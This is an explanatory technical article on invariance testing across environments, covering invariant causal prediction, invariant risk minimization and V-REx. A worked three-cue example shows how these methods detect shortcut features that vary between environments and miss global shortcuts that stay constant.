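# Invariance testing across environments: how it detects shortcut features, and why it misses shortcuts that never vary

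## Shortcut features, environments and the question an invariance test asks

Invariance testing is a technique in statistics and machine learning for judging which cues in a data set a predictive model should be allowed to rely on. It needs data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or years. An analyst checks whether each cue has the same relation to the quantity being predicted in every source, and rejects the cue if it doesn't. Statisticians have used this idea to find causes among named variables, in a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). Machine-learning researchers later built it into the training of neural networks, most prominently as invariant risk minimization (IRM). The technique cannot distinguish a misleading cue from a sound one if the cue misleads to the same degree in every source.

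Models often predict well for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was in the top right or bottom left, and the moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

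Geirhos and colleagues call position, in this case, a *shortcut feature*, which is a feature that helps on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Shape is the intended feature, or *core feature*. The designers want the model to use the relation between shape and the label (the answer the model has to predict), and they expect that relation to hold wherever the model will work. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a less artificial case, in which a pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a decent guess from that hospital's share of pneumonia cases.

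Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on the task and cannot be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds, where water in the background predicts a water bird. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the core feature and the body is the shortcut. An invariance test can at most provide evidence about whether a feature is a shortcut for a given task.

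### Why held-out data cannot reveal a shortcut

Ordinary training offers little protection. Its standard form is empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the examples and choose the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. By this criterion a shortcut that lowers the average loss counts for as much as any other feature.

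Developers then check the predictor on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. Because the split is random, the held-out data has the same distribution as the training data, and therefore the same shortcuts. A predictor can solve the star-and-moon task by at least three rules: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three score well on held-out pictures, and adding more pictures of the same kind, however many, would not separate them. According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a good held-out score amounts to a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The data in deployment, when people put the model to use, may follow a different distribution.

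The usual shuffling of data also discards information that would help to tell a stable pattern from an accidental one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IRM, gives the example of the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark based on NIST, mixed the writers evenly between training and test sets. After that mixing, nobody can see which patterns hold for one group of writers and fail for another.

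### The invariance condition

An invariance test therefore starts from data whose source is recorded. Each part collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one year, is an *environment*. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of cow photographs from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in the second, 90% do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength differs, and they take that difference as the reason to discard the link. Pooling the photographs would hide the difference and show only a strong link.

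Write $Y$ for the label, $E$ for the environment and $Z$ for the feature under test. $Z$ can be a single measured variable, a set of variables, or a representation that a network computes from the raw input. The invariance condition is that

$$P(Y \mid Z, E=e) = P(Y \mid Z, E=e') \quad \text{for all training environments } e, e',$$

or, in the notation of conditional independence, $Y \perp E \mid Z$. For someone who already knows $Z$, finding out which hospital an example came from should not change the odds of any label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the condition for sets of named variables, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses the name "invariance condition" for the version with a learned representation. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for slightly less, namely that the average of $Y$ given the representation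 agree across environments. For a label with only two values the average fixes the whole distribution, so there the difference disappears.

A feature can satisfy the condition without being useful. If a feature has the same value in every example, it predicts nothing, but it still satisfies the condition as long as each environment has the same mix of labels. A pass is therefore only interesting for features that also predict the label. The condition also places no constraint on feature values that appear in only one environment. For example, if every hospital has its own metal token on its X-rays, the token already identifies the hospital, so $E$ adds nothing to it and the condition holds trivially even though the token is a shortcut.

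### Why a core feature should pass

The usual argument that core features satisfy the condition is causal. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Let $C$ be the look of the lesion, $Y$ the doctor's diagnosis, $A$ the ink mark and $E$ the clinic. With an arrow for each direct cause, the graph is

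$$C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow A \leftarrow E.$$

Clinics may also see different patients, which would add an arrow from $E$ to $C$. What matters is that no arrow runs from $E$ to $Y$: doctors in every clinic read the same lesion in the same way. The probabilities then factor as

$$P(C, Y, A \mid E) = P(C \mid E)\; P(Y \mid C)\; P(A \mid Y, E).$$

The middle factor does not contain $E$, so $C$ satisfies the invariance condition. The ink mark generally does not, because the chance of cancer given a mark depends on how freely the clinic uses its pens, which is part of the last factor.

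The general assumption here is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) formulates it as the claim that changing the mechanism that produces one variable from its causes does not change the other mechanisms. Mere associations may not hold after such a change. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of storks, whose frequency predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not change the number of births.

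More exactly, Peters and colleagues state that the distribution of $Y$ given all of its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than $Y$. If the analyst leaves out a direct cause, the remaining ones may fail the invariance test. Even the core feature can fail it if the environments differ in how the label itself arises, for example because two clinics diagnose by different criteria.

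In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause $X_1$ plus noise gives $Y$, and $Y$ plus noise gives an effect $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, a difference that is real but easy to overlook. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight above 0.9 and $X_1$ a weight below 0.1, because $X_2$ is the better predictor as long as nothing disturbs it.

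A causal graph over the raw inputs makes little sense for images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the invariance assumption is unlikely to hold for pixels, though it could hold for the hidden variables behind a picture, such as the shape of an animal. This is one reason IRM learns a representation instead of testing inputs one by one.

### A running example with three cues

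Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, coded +1 or −1, in each of two environments of equal size. Three cues, also coded +1 or −1, are independent of one another given the label and agree with it at the following rates.

| Cue | Kind of feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | core feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | environment-dependent shortcut | 90% | 80% | 85% |
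| G | global shortcut | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The designers expect only C to hold in deployment. The rates for C and A are those of Colored MNIST, a test problem from Arjovsky and colleagues. In it, a handwritten digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and its colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses a similar model with one core and one spurious feature. The numbers also fit the causal graph above, since they are the same if C is the coin toss, C produces the label with 75% reliability, and the label then produces A and G.

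Because the label is positive half the time, a cue's agreement rate is also the probability of a positive label when the cue is positive. A violates the invariance condition because a positive A means a 90% chance of a positive label in environment 1 and an 80% chance in environment 2. C and G satisfy it. If only 20% of the labels in environment 2 were positive, and the cues still agreed with the label at the rates in the table, a positive G in environment 2 would go with a positive label 59% of the time instead of 85%. Both G and C would then fail the test.

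When a developer pools the two environments, A and G each match the label 85% of the time, and C matches it 75% of the time. With enough data, ERM learns a predictor that follows A and G when they agree and uses C when they disagree. This predictor is right 91.4% of the time on both training and held-out data. If A and G lose their connection with the label in deployment and match it only half the time, the pooled predictor's accuracy falls to 62.5%, while C alone stays at 75%.

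### Constant correlation and complete correlation

G is a *global shortcut*, a shortcut whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. The definition does not require a particular strength. At a constant 85% agreement, G and the label still disagree in 15 of every 100 examples. If they agreed in every example in every environment, the correlation would be *complete*, and no training example would distinguish G from the label. Position in the star-and-moon pictures was completely correlated with the label in this way. Steinmann and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of spurious correlation for excluding complete correlations. In their view, the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and even a correlation of one can be spurious.

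Constant and complete correlation satisfy the invariance condition equally well. With 85% agreement, however, the data contain exceptions that an investigator can look for. A predictor that copies G also makes errors during training, so ERM can reduce training error by putting some weight on C. Under complete correlation, the same predictor makes no errors, so using C cannot reduce training error further, and the data contain no example of the right answer when G is wrong.

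In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term zero diversity for the case where the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every environment. They prove, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, that no amount of data identifies the invariant part in this case. Zhao likewise remarks that a shortcut feature is not revealed as unstable if its correlation with the label is equal in all training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text, states that the method works only if the spurious correlations vary between training environments.

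The term "underspecification" fits less well. D'Amour and colleagues use it for a training procedure that could return many predictors with equally good held-out scores but different behaviour in deployment. They distinguish this from cases in which the shortcut improves the held-out score. G at 85% is such a case, because the best predictor without G reaches only 85% on the pooled data, against 91.4% with it. G at 100% would count as underspecification only if the core feature could predict the label perfectly by itself, as shape can for the stars and moons.

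## Testing named features for invariance

When the features are columns in a table, such as age, blood pressure or the make of a scanner, an analyst can test them for invariance without training a neural network. The standard procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests sets of features rather than single ones, because a core feature tested alone can fail if the label has another direct cause.

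### The ICP procedure

With $p$ features, there are $2^p$ sets to consider, including the empty set and the set of all features. Peters and colleagues treat them as follows.

1. For each set $S$, test the hypothesis that the distribution of the label given the features in $S$ is the same in all environments, at a significance level $\alpha$ such as 5%.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
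3. Report the features that all the kept sets share:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Several sets usually pass, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which of them is the set of direct causes of the label. A feature that appears in every passing set must be a direct cause, because the set of direct causes is one of them. The empty set passes if the label is equally frequent in all environments. In that case the intersection of the passing sets is empty, and the analyst can stop testing.

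Peters and colleagues applied the procedure to 4,739 American school pupils with 13 recorded attributes, and asked which attributes cause a pupil to obtain a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils living less than 10 miles from a four-year college and pupils living further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because the two groups obtained degrees at different rates. Only the pupil's score on an achievement test and having a father without a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero.

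### What ICP guarantees, and on what assumptions

Let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes of the label, which in this setting are the core features. The guarantee is

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because $S^*$ satisfies the invariance condition, which means a valid test keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever the test keeps $S^*$, the intersection of the kept sets contains only features in $S^*$. The guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for running $2^p$ tests. Wrongly keeping other sets can only remove features from the intersection.

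The guarantee limits the chance of reporting a feature that is not a direct cause. It does not ensure that any direct causes will be found, so reporting no features always satisfies it.

The main assumption is that no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes. Environments may differ in almost anything else, and the analyst doesn't need to know what differs. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the label and the features. The division into environments must not depend on the label or on its consequences. If the label is whether someone earned a degree, the analyst can divide people by their distance to a college, since that comes before the degree. If the label is a diagnosis, grouping patients by the ward they went to afterward would be a mistake, because the ward can depend on the diagnosis.

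In simulations covering 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every rival method reached 40% or more in at least one setting. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise. They also tried ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, where they could check its answers against experiments that deleted single genes. ICP identified eight checkable cause-and-effect pairs, and the deletions confirmed six, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time.

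### The three cues with 1,000 cases per environment

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 cases from each environment of the running example. Testing a single cue then amounts to comparing its agreement rates. For A these are 90% and 80%, so the expected difference is 0.10, with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

which gives $z \approx 6.3$. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion samples, so the test rejects A. For G the expected difference is zero, at this sample size or any other. A test at the 5% level rejects G about one time in twenty, exactly as often as it rejects C.

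ICP needs the result for every set of cues. The table gives the probability of a positive label when all the cues in each set are positive.

| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 50.0% | 50.0% | yes |
| C | 75.0% | 75.0% | yes |
| G | 85.0% | 85.0% | yes |
| C, G | 94.4% | 94.4% | yes |
| A | 90.0% | 80.0% | no |
| A, C | 96.4% | 92.3% | no |
| A, G | 98.1% | 95.8% | no |
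| A, C, G | 99.4% | 98.6% | no |

The four invariant sets have no cue in common, so ICP selects none. The empty set is invariant because the label is equally frequent in both environments, and that alone is enough to produce this result. Excluding the empty set would not help, since {C} and {G} don't overlap either. The analyst has good evidence against A but none that favours C over G. Someone who removes A and trusts the remaining cues will keep the global shortcut.

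A rejected cue can still be useful. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, describe a classifier of cows and camels whose background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background, which is safe if the link might reverse in deployment but loses accuracy wherever the background still matches the animal more than half the time.

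A different pair of environments would let ICP find C. Suppose C is positive in half the cases in environment 1 but a fifth in environment 2, and everything else in the example is unchanged, so C still produces the label with 75% reliability. Positive labels then fall from 50% to 35%, so the empty set fails. G also fails on its own, because the chance of a positive label given a positive G drops from 85% to about 75%. The sets that pass are {C} and {C, G}, and ICP returns C. A model that uses both G and C still satisfies the invariance condition, so the test would not reject it.

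### Which sets pass when the environments differ enough

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves exactly which sets pass under favourable conditions. Write $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ for the direct causes of the label (its parents in the causal graph) and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ for its descendants, the features that the label influences directly or through other features. The invariant sets are then

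$$\{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\; S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}.$$

The set of direct causes is the smallest invariant set, but generally not the only one. If you add a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label, the set stays invariant. In simulations with eight features, three of them direct causes, Patel's test accepted these larger sets 92% to 100% of the time.

People often summarise the favourable conditions as "sufficiently diverse environments". Patel splits this into two requirements that can fail separately:

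- *Parent activation*: leaving out any direct cause makes the label's distribution given the remaining features differ between environments. This usually requires environments that shift every direct cause.
- *Descendant activation*: including any descendant of the label has the same effect. It is enough that, for each descendant, some environment disturbs a mechanism on the path from the label to it.

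The running example lacks both. C has the same distribution in the two environments, so the empty set passes. Nothing disturbs G, so {G} and {C, G} also pass. Shifting C, as in the variant above, provides parent activation but still leaves G undisturbed.

Shifting the causes is not always enough for parent activation. If the label responds to its causes along a curve that flattens out, a large shift in one cause can push cases onto the flat part, where changes in the other causes no longer affect the label. Leaving out those other causes then makes no visible difference. Patel notes that we cannot tell from the data whether this kind of cancellation has occurred.

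When parent activation weakens, ICP tends to return few features or none. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and four direct causes, a kernel-based version of ICP had an average overlap with the true set of 0.41 (where 1 is perfect) when every environment perturbed every cause. The overlap fell to 0.15 when each cause was perturbed in only one environment, and to 0.03 when none was. In the last case, it returned almost no features, and false features remained rare.

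This is a reason to report the intersection of all passing sets rather than the smallest one, even though theory singles out the smallest. A single small set accepted by mistake determines the result under the smallest-set rule. With 2,000 cases, that rule produced 0.62 false features per run, and the intersection produced none.

### What the test compares

ICP leaves open how to test a given set. Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear regression. The first fits a regression to all environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than noise would explain. The second, faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted labels) across environments.

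For a yes-or-no label, they suggest fitting a logistic regression instead and comparing, for example, the mean residuals across environments. In the running example, comparing the means would miss A. The pooled model predicts a positive label with probability 85% when A is positive and 15% when it is negative. The true figures in environment 1 are 90% and 10%, so the residuals average +0.05 for positive A and −0.05 for negative A. These averages cancel because positive and negative A are equally common. In environment 2 the signs are reversed and the averages cancel again, so the mean residual is zero in both environments. The residual variances do differ, at about 0.09 and 0.16, so comparing them would detect the change, as does the comparison of agreement rates above.

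*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends ICP to binary, ordered, count and censored labels. Its main test checks whether the residuals still vary with the environment once the features are known, averaging the differences over all feature values. That average is zero for A too, because the residuals are higher in environment 1 when A is positive and lower by the same amount when A is negative. An analyst with binary labels should therefore also compare the environments at each value of the feature, at least for small feature sets.

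Comparing only regression coefficients can miss a change in how a feature depends on the label, as a small model from Gu and colleagues shows. The feature equals half the label plus noise in one environment and twice the label plus noise in the other. Regressing the label on the feature gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, even though the feature's dependence on the label has quadrupled. The variance of the residuals does change, falling from 0.8 to 0.2. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, therefore require both the coefficients and the average squared error to be constant. They report that tests built on this stricter requirement detect causes more often than ICP's residual tests, in simulations and on data from a controlled physical system.

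### Calibration: how often the test rejects a set it should keep

ICP's guarantee requires a test that, at the 5% level, rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time. Such a test is easy to build for three binary cues but hard to build for continuous features with unknown, curved effects. Patel compared several test designs on simulated data with ten features, five environments and 2,000 cases. For the three middle columns, each test received the true set of direct causes, so every rejection was a Type I error. These columns differ in whether the label was generated with a straight-line effect, a curved effect without a ceiling, or one that flattens out. The last column shows power, which is how often the test rejected a set containing the direct causes plus one descendant of the label.

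| Design | Errors, linear | Errors, curved | Errors, flattening | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare cases with similar predicted labels | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, cases grouped by features (adopted) | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

The top two rows show designs that an analyst might naturally try. Comparing cases with similar predicted labels fails because two cases can have the same prediction but very different features. If the environments contain different kinds of cases, that difference looks like a change in the label's behaviour. The generalised covariance measure, a standard test of conditional independence, has to estimate a case's environment from its features. When the environments are far apart, the features almost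 determine the environment, the estimate breaks down, and the test rejects nearly everything.

Patel adopted a design that fits a flexible model, groups cases with similar features, and compares residuals across environments within each group. It shuffles the environment labels inside the groups to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Its error rates are tolerable, though still above 5%. The trade-off is that it detects an added descendant only 28% of the time, so an unstable shortcut added to a set that already contains the core features will usually go undetected.

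Part of this loss is unavoidable because the core features already explain much of the label, so the shortcut adds less information. The loss is mild in the running example. With 1,000 cases per environment, the test almost always rejects A alone but rejects {A, C, G} in just over 90% of samples, because the cases are spread over eight combinations of cue values.

ICP needs environments that differ a lot, but the tests are least reliable when they do, because few cases from different environments have comparable features. Poor calibration also undermines the guarantee. At a sample size of 1,000, Patel's intersection rule reported 0.38 false features per run. In theory, it would report none if the test always kept the true set.

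All of these rates come from one family of simulated data with known causes, and Patel's attempts to build a benchmark from real data lost calibration. The exact figures will not carry over to a hospital's records, but the method of checking does. An analyst can keep the real features and environments, generate artificial labels by one fixed rule, and measure how often the test rejects the features in that rule. If that rate is far above 5%, a rejection on the real labels is weak evidence against invariance.

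### The cost of searching all sets

The number of sets to test doubles with every added feature. Thirteen features give 8,192 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number. An analyst who assumes that the label has at most $s$ direct causes can skip all larger sets. The analyst can also shortlist candidate features with an ordinary regression method first. The guarantee then weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, provided the shortlist contains all the direct causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the yeast study they did both, choosing ten candidate genes for each target and testing sets of at most three, which left 176 sets per target.

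A proof by Gu and colleagues suggests that no efficient algorithm can remove the problem in general. They consider the simplest version, with two environments, linear regression, and exact knowledge of all variances and covariances, so limited data plays no part. Even then, deciding whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard. A method that could solve every instance in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

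The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into an invariance problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three true-or-false terms. For each clause, Gu and colleagues create seven features, one for each of the eight possible assignments that satisfies it. They add one more feature for the whole puzzle, and choose the covariances in the second environment so that features representing contradictory assignments disturb each other's coefficients. A set of features is then invariant only if its features represent one assignment per clause without contradiction, and so solve the puzzle.

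The difficulty does not come from having too many answers to choose among, since it persists even when at most one non-trivial invariant set exists. It also persists when an approximate answer is enough. In the worst case, testing all the small sets does not show whether a larger one is invariant, so a search that assumes few direct causes can miss an invariant set if that assumption is wrong.

These are constructed worst cases, and real data may be easier. Gu and colleagues show that testing features one at a time is enough in their linear model if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment and the environments expose every spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues turn the search into an optimization problem. For each feature, they look for the most nearly invariant set that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly not invariant, the feature must belong to every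 invariant set, and so to ICP's answer. Their solver can discard whole groups of sets without testing each one, though it may still be slow on the hardest instances. It also reports how far its best solution could be from the optimum, so the analyst will know when the search is incomplete.

### When the test rejects a core feature

The test can also reject a feature that isn't a shortcut when the environments break ICP's main assumption, for example because one site labels from biopsies and another from a doctor's impression.

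Suppose C agrees with the label 75% of the time in environment 1 but 65% in environment 2, because the annotators in environment 2 follow a different standard. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.020, so $z$ is about 4.9 and the test rejects C. If G still agrees with the annotators' labels 85% of the time in both environments, it passes. An analyst who tests the features one by one would then discard C, the core feature, and keep G, the shortcut.

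ICP is more conservative. Here the empty set and {G} both pass, and because their intersection is empty, ICP selects no features. If the new standard also changes how many labels are positive, every set may fail. Peters and colleagues also treat that outcome as an empty answer, but it calls for a different response. If many sets pass but share no feature, the environments are too similar to identify a cause. If no set passes, an assumption has probably failed: labelling differs, there is a hidden variable, or the table lacks one of the direct causes. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

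A third possibility is that the true set fails and some wrong set passes. Peters and colleagues show that even then, under some further assumptions, ICP with high probability reports only features that influence the label directly or indirectly, not features that the label influences.

ICP can tolerate a few environments in which labelling may have changed. Peters and colleagues propose that the analyst choose the number $V$ of such environments to allow for, and accept a set of features if it is invariant across some group containing all but $V$ of the environments. The analyst doesn't need to know which environments are affected. This method cannot work with two environments, since setting one aside leaves nothing to compare. It also makes shortcuts more likely to pass the test. With $V=1$ and ten hospitals, a shortcut that behaves differently in only one hospital will pass.

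The records alone often cannot show which explanation is right. A cue that agrees with the label 75% of the time at one site and 65% at another could be a core feature if the sites label inconsistently, or an environment-dependent shortcut if they label consistently. The counts would be the same in both cases. The direct way to find out is to give annotators from both sites the same cases and compare their labels.

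## Training a model under an invariance penalty

ICP needs a list of candidate features, which photographs and text don't come with. Methods for such data therefore search for features and check their invariance at the same time. They train a neural network to predict the label and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is meant to grow when the network relies on features whose relation to the label differs between environments.

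### IRM as a two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into a few numbers, and a classifier $w$ turns those numbers into a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total loss for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

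For example, suppose $\Phi$ passes on the background colour in the cow photographs from two countries. The best classifier for the country with more cows on grass then gives green more weight than the best classifier for the other country. No single $w$ is optimal in both countries, so $\Phi$ has to discard the background.

This is a two-level problem because each constraint is itself a training problem. To check one candidate $\Phi$, a developer would have to find the best classifier for every environment, and repeat this after each small change to $\Phi$. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived an approximation, IRMv1.

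### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure is the distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, but it works poorly as a penalty. In their example, $X_1$ is a cause of the label, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the representation is $(X_1, kX_2)$, where $k$ scales the effect. At $k=0$ the penalty is zero, as it should be. At a tiny non-zero $k$, each environment's best classifier compensates with a huge weight on $kX_2$, so the distance is enormous. Gradient-based training has little chance of finding an isolated good point like $k=0$. The penalty also falls back toward zero as $k$ grows, which rewards heavy use of the shortcut.

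A better measure for a linear classifier with squared loss is how badly $w$ violates the equations that the optimal classifier satisfies:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] \big\|^2 .$$

This changes smoothly with $k$ and has its minimum at $k=0$ in the example.

The penalty can still be shrunk without changing the predictor. Dividing $\Phi$ by 1,000 and multiplying $w$ by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but makes the penalty a million times smaller. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues set $w=1$ and let $\Phi$ be the whole predictor, with a single score as its output. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) justifies this choice by showing that if some non-zero $w$ and $\Phi$ solve the problem, then so do the number 1 and the product $w \cdot \Phi$.

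With squared loss, the expression inside the norm is then half the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$, taken at $w=1$. The derivative exists for other smooth losses too, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left| \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right|^2 .$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the scores by a common factor cannot reduce the loss there. If a model relies on an environment-dependent shortcut, its scores will typically be too small in magnitude where the shortcut is strong and too large where it is weak, so the derivative will be negative in one environment and positive in the other.

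Developers estimate the derivative from small random batches of examples. These estimates are noisy, so their squares are too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the estimates from two separate batches in the same environment.

They also left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could have both a zero penalty and a low loss. The question arises because the penalty, with $w$ fixed to a number, covers only rescaling, whereas the original constraint covers every possible classifier.

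### V-REx: equal loss in every environment

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, compares the losses themselves:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ is the number of environments. Again $\beta=0$ gives ERM, and a very large $\beta$ forces the losses to be equal.

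The reasoning is that differences between the training environments may be larger in deployment. If a model does somewhat worse at the training hospital where a cue is weaker, it will probably do much worse at a hospital where the cue is absent or reversed. Equalizing the training losses removes that trend, but often by raising the loss in the easiest environment.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses across environments can be enough to identify causes in a linear causal model. Suppose the environments include three different interventions on every feature, each setting the feature to a fixed value. A predictor with the same squared error in every environment must then have the true causal coefficients. For any other predictor, equal error would require all three values to solve the same quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. The theorem requires interventions on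 every feature, so it does not rule out reliance on a shortcut that no intervention changes.

The proof also assumes that the label is equally noisy everywhere. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the label is noisier in the second environment. Predicting the label from its cause is correct, but gives an average squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so V-REx penalizes it. IRMv1 does not, because rescaling the prediction wouldn't reduce the error in either environment. Krueger and colleagues confirm that V-REx performs poorly on tasks of this kind. IRMv1 is the safer choice when one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than another's.

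### The original Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a problem in which they controlled the shortcut. They gave each MNIST image of a handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape agreed with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the final label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of images in the test environment.

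The label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape during training. A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the training images and 10% of the time on the test images. One that identifies the shape perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time on both.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx with the same settings.

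| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (IRMv1 penalty) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

The ERM model relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours were reversed. Both penalized models came close to the accuracy of the greyscale model, which had no colour information.

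The experiment shows that the penalty can work, but not that a developer would have found the right settings. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept those with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on test loss. But the run with the best value of IRMv1's own training objective had a notably worse test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

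Results are sensitive to the penalty schedule. In these runs, the penalty weight $\lambda$ stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and a million. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the schedule.

Krueger and colleagues also made the two training environments differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. At strong imbalances, none of 340 random settings of IRM beat guessing on the test environment. V-REx beat guessing in 2.0% to 23.7% of its trials, depending on the kind of imbalance, but someone without test data would have trouble finding the V-REx settings that did.

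### Using a penalized model as a detector

To find shortcuts with these methods, a developer trains two models on the same data, one with ERM and one with the penalty. Any feature that the ERM model uses and the penalized model does not is a suspected shortcut.

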